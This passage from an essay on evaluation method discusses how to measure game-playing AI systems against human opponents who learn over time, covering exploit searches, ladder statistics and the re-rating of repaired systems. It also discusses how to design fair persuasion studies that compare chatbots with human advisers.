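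The two programs can also be too alike. Kellin Pelrine's attack on KataGo also worked on Leela Zero, so a study that used Leela Zero as its unfamiliar opponent would have counted an exploit as general skill. The best choice for B is a program from a different developer, trained with a different method. Even then, the control measures improvement that carries over to B, and some of that improvement may come from an exploit that works on both programs.

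### A few experts, or hundreds of ladder games

Angliss and colleagues tested their top-rated one-team agent against three people. It won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some matches against an expert who had qualified for the game's world championships. According to the feedback, the agent was very strong at first but played noticeably worse in certain situations, and strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row.

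This is direct testimony that a first-session rating would have been too high, but it is hard to use. Angliss and colleagues don't say how many games counted as "enough", or how many the expert played. The results against the other two people also leave the agent's true win rate very uncertain. Five wins out of five are compatible with any rate of 55 per cent or more, and two out of five with any rate from about 5 to 85 per cent.

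In their other, much more decisive test, they trained an exploiter against the best agent from each of four groups, which had trained with 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams. After 3 million training steps, all four exploiters were winning about 100 per cent of their games. A person making a decision every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need almost three years to take that many steps, so the result shows how exploitable the agents were but is little guide to how soon a person would find their weaknesses. The human games suggest that strong players can find some of these weaknesses fairly soon, and recording five or ten more games per person might have shown how soon.

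Straka and colleagues have far more human data. Between 8 April and 8 June 2026, their Generals.io agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82 per cent) against 173 accounts. One person, Mithraaaa, played 249 of those games. The agent's average therefore includes a lot of practised play, though a few people did nearly all of the practising. In the Dota 2 Arena, by contrast, almost half the games were a team's first.

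The same version of the agent occasionally met the two strongest humans again after the two months, up to 20 September:

| Opponent | Agent's record, April to June | Agent's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 184–65 (74%) | 5–2 (71%) |
| shimatetsu | 25–17 (60%) | 7–1 (88%) |
| Both | 209–82 (72%) | 12–3 (80%) |

The table shows no sign that either player had learned to beat the agent. But the later record is only 15 games, which are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 52 to 96 per cent, so the agent could have lost nearly all of its advantage or gained a lot.

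The weekly standings also suggest that the community was not working out how to beat the agent. One of the agent's accounts was first in all ten weeks that overlapped the test, and its lead over the best rival account grew from 2.65 rating points on the site's own scale in the first week to 16.77 in the last. If opponents had been learning to beat it, the lead should have shrunk. However, the site started a new season partway through, and it lowers the ratings of people who stop playing. In the last three weeks, the runner-up was not an account known to belong to either Mithraaaa or shimatetsu, so some of the growth may have come from the strongest rivals playing less.

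The most useful evidence is in the 249 games. The record for April to June isn't broken down by date, but the researchers have released every game with its start time. Comparing the first half of Mithraaaa's games with the second would take an afternoon and could detect a change of about 11 percentage points, or roughly 100 rating points, at two standard errors. The first half would not be a true first session, though, because earlier versions of the agent had already played on one of the accounts.

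Subtracting one published total from another can also mislead. An earlier version of the paper gives the agent's record against shimatetsu as 27–12, and the later version gives 25–17 for April to June. Adding games can't reduce the number of wins, so the two totals must cover different sets of games, and subtracting them doesn't show how the agent did in the later games.

### What anonymous play hides

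SearchBot and Cicero both played Diplomacy anonymously, so people could hardly use what they had learned about either program in earlier games. A score from anonymous play is therefore close to a first-session rating, however many games people played, and it poorly predicts how a system will score when opponents can identify it.

The Generals.io agent played under named accounts, and people knew they were playing a bot, so its opponents could use what they had learned about it. A study with enough resources should keep the agent anonymous in some games and label it in others. The difference in score would show how much people gain from recognising the opponent. Some of that gain may come from just knowing that it is a machine, so a third group could be told that they are playing a program but not which one.

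Anonymity among human players causes a separate problem, because one person can use several accounts. Mithraaaa played under three names and shimatetsu under two. A researcher who counted each account as a person would have recorded these two very experienced players as several strong newcomers. Straka and colleagues sensibly merged accounts only when the players confirmed that they owned them, so other duplicates probably remain. A first-session rating from a public ladder may therefore include some people who have already played many games under another name.

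### Budgeting a search for exploits

A search for exploits needs a budget set in advance, because otherwise the developers will tend to stop when they feel reassured. The budget can be hours, games, computing power or prize money, and how it is divided among testers matters as well as the total. A hundred people with one hour each will try many ideas and develop none of them, while one person with a hundred hours may develop a difficult plan but miss an easy one. A thorough search would combine some of the breadth of the Dota 2 Arena with some of the depth of the Capture the Flag test.

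Someone who reads the results should be able to find:

- who or what searched, and how good they were at the game;
- the hours, games and computing power used, the last also as a share of what it took to train the system;
- what the searchers could see, such as game records, the system's evaluations or its internal numbers;
- where trained exploiters started from, and how many independent attempts there were;
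- the best win rate on fresh games, and how far into the search it appeared;
- whether a person could learn the exploit, and after how much practice.

The exploiter's starting point belongs on this list because an exploiter that never wins has nothing to learn from. Angliss and colleagues started theirs from a network that imitated human players, since one that began with random moves could struggle to win at all against a strong agent. They also recommend several attempts whenever the exploiter wins less than 100 per cent of the time, because each attempt gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is.

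Fresh games are necessary because a search selects the best result, which luck can inflate. If an exploiter has a 50 per cent chance of winning each game throughout training, and researchers test it at 50 points with 100 games each time, its best result will be around 61 per cent by luck alone. Another hundred games against the same version would bring the figure back towards 50 per cent.

Failing to find an exploit is weak evidence that none exists unless the search was likely to find one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an exploit exists, and that the search would find an existing one 30 per cent of the time. After a failed search, the chance that one exists is still 41 per cent. If the search would find an existing one 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 9 per cent. The conclusion depends on this detection rate, which search reports seldom estimate.

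One way to estimate it is to run the same search, with the same budget, on a version that has a known weakness. For Go, KataGo's networks from before the retraining would work. If the searchers don't find the cyclic attack there, their failure to find a weakness in a newer network is very weak evidence that it has none. This test somewhat overstates the searchers' ability, since people who have heard of the old attack will look for it first, and a new system's weakness may be harder to find.

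### Re-rating a repaired system

A repaired system is a new version and needs a new label and a new rating. Its developers need to check that the old exploit no longer works, but that is the easiest test to pass. The May 2024 KataGo network almost always beat the old cyclic attacker, then lost 75 per cent of its games to a new one. The repaired version should therefore face a new search for exploits with at least the original budget, and the searchers should start from everything they learned about the previous version.

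The developers should also check the repaired system's ordinary strength, since a repair can make a system worse at everything else. They need games against people who have never played any version to get a new first-session rating. They also need games against people who practised against the old version, to see how much of what those players learned still works. These experienced players are also likely to find the next weakness first.

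If the developers plan to keep repairing the system, as Libratus's developers did each night, a rating of one frozen version only partly measures how well the system will perform against opponents who learn. The developers should also report how long each exploit worked before the repair and how many games it affected. A weakness that lasts an afternoon does much less harm than one that lasts a year, even if a best response would exploit either one to win equally often.

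### Persuasion studies

In a persuasion study, instead of wins, researchers can measure how far the listener's opinion shifts, whether the listener switches to the persuader's answer, or whether the listener gives something up, such as real money. The measure has to stay the same in every session. So does the comparison group, because opinions drift over several weeks even when nobody is trying to change them.

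The same listener can't usually be persuaded of the same thing twice, so each session needs a new topic. Topics differ in difficulty and in how firmly people hold their opinions, so the order should be random for each listener. Otherwise a run of difficult topics at the end will look like growing resistance. Researchers also have to decide how often the persuader will be right and whether listeners will find out, since both had a large effect on trust in the experiments with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

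Human persuaders need the same number of sessions as the AI, with the same listeners throughout. Listeners get used to any persuader, and part of the change over time may come from their growing wary of persuasion in general. When GPT-5 and the human advisers were each right half the time, GPT-5's lead shrank from 24 points on the first question to 10 on the last. A study that tested GPT-5 over five questions but gave each human adviser only one would have compared GPT-5's last score (55 per cent) with the humans' first (50 per cent). It would have reported a lead of 5 points, which is too low for both new and experienced listeners.

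Unlike a frozen model, the human persuaders also improve. After a few sessions they know what a particular listener cares about, and they have had practice at persuading people in general. To separate these two effects, some persuaders can switch to new listeners for the last session. Some listeners can also switch to an unfamiliar persuader, which serves the same purpose as program B in the game study. If a listener who has learned to doubt one chatbot is just as doubtful of a different one, the drop in the first chatbot's score is not specific to that chatbot, and its developers would gain little by changing its style.
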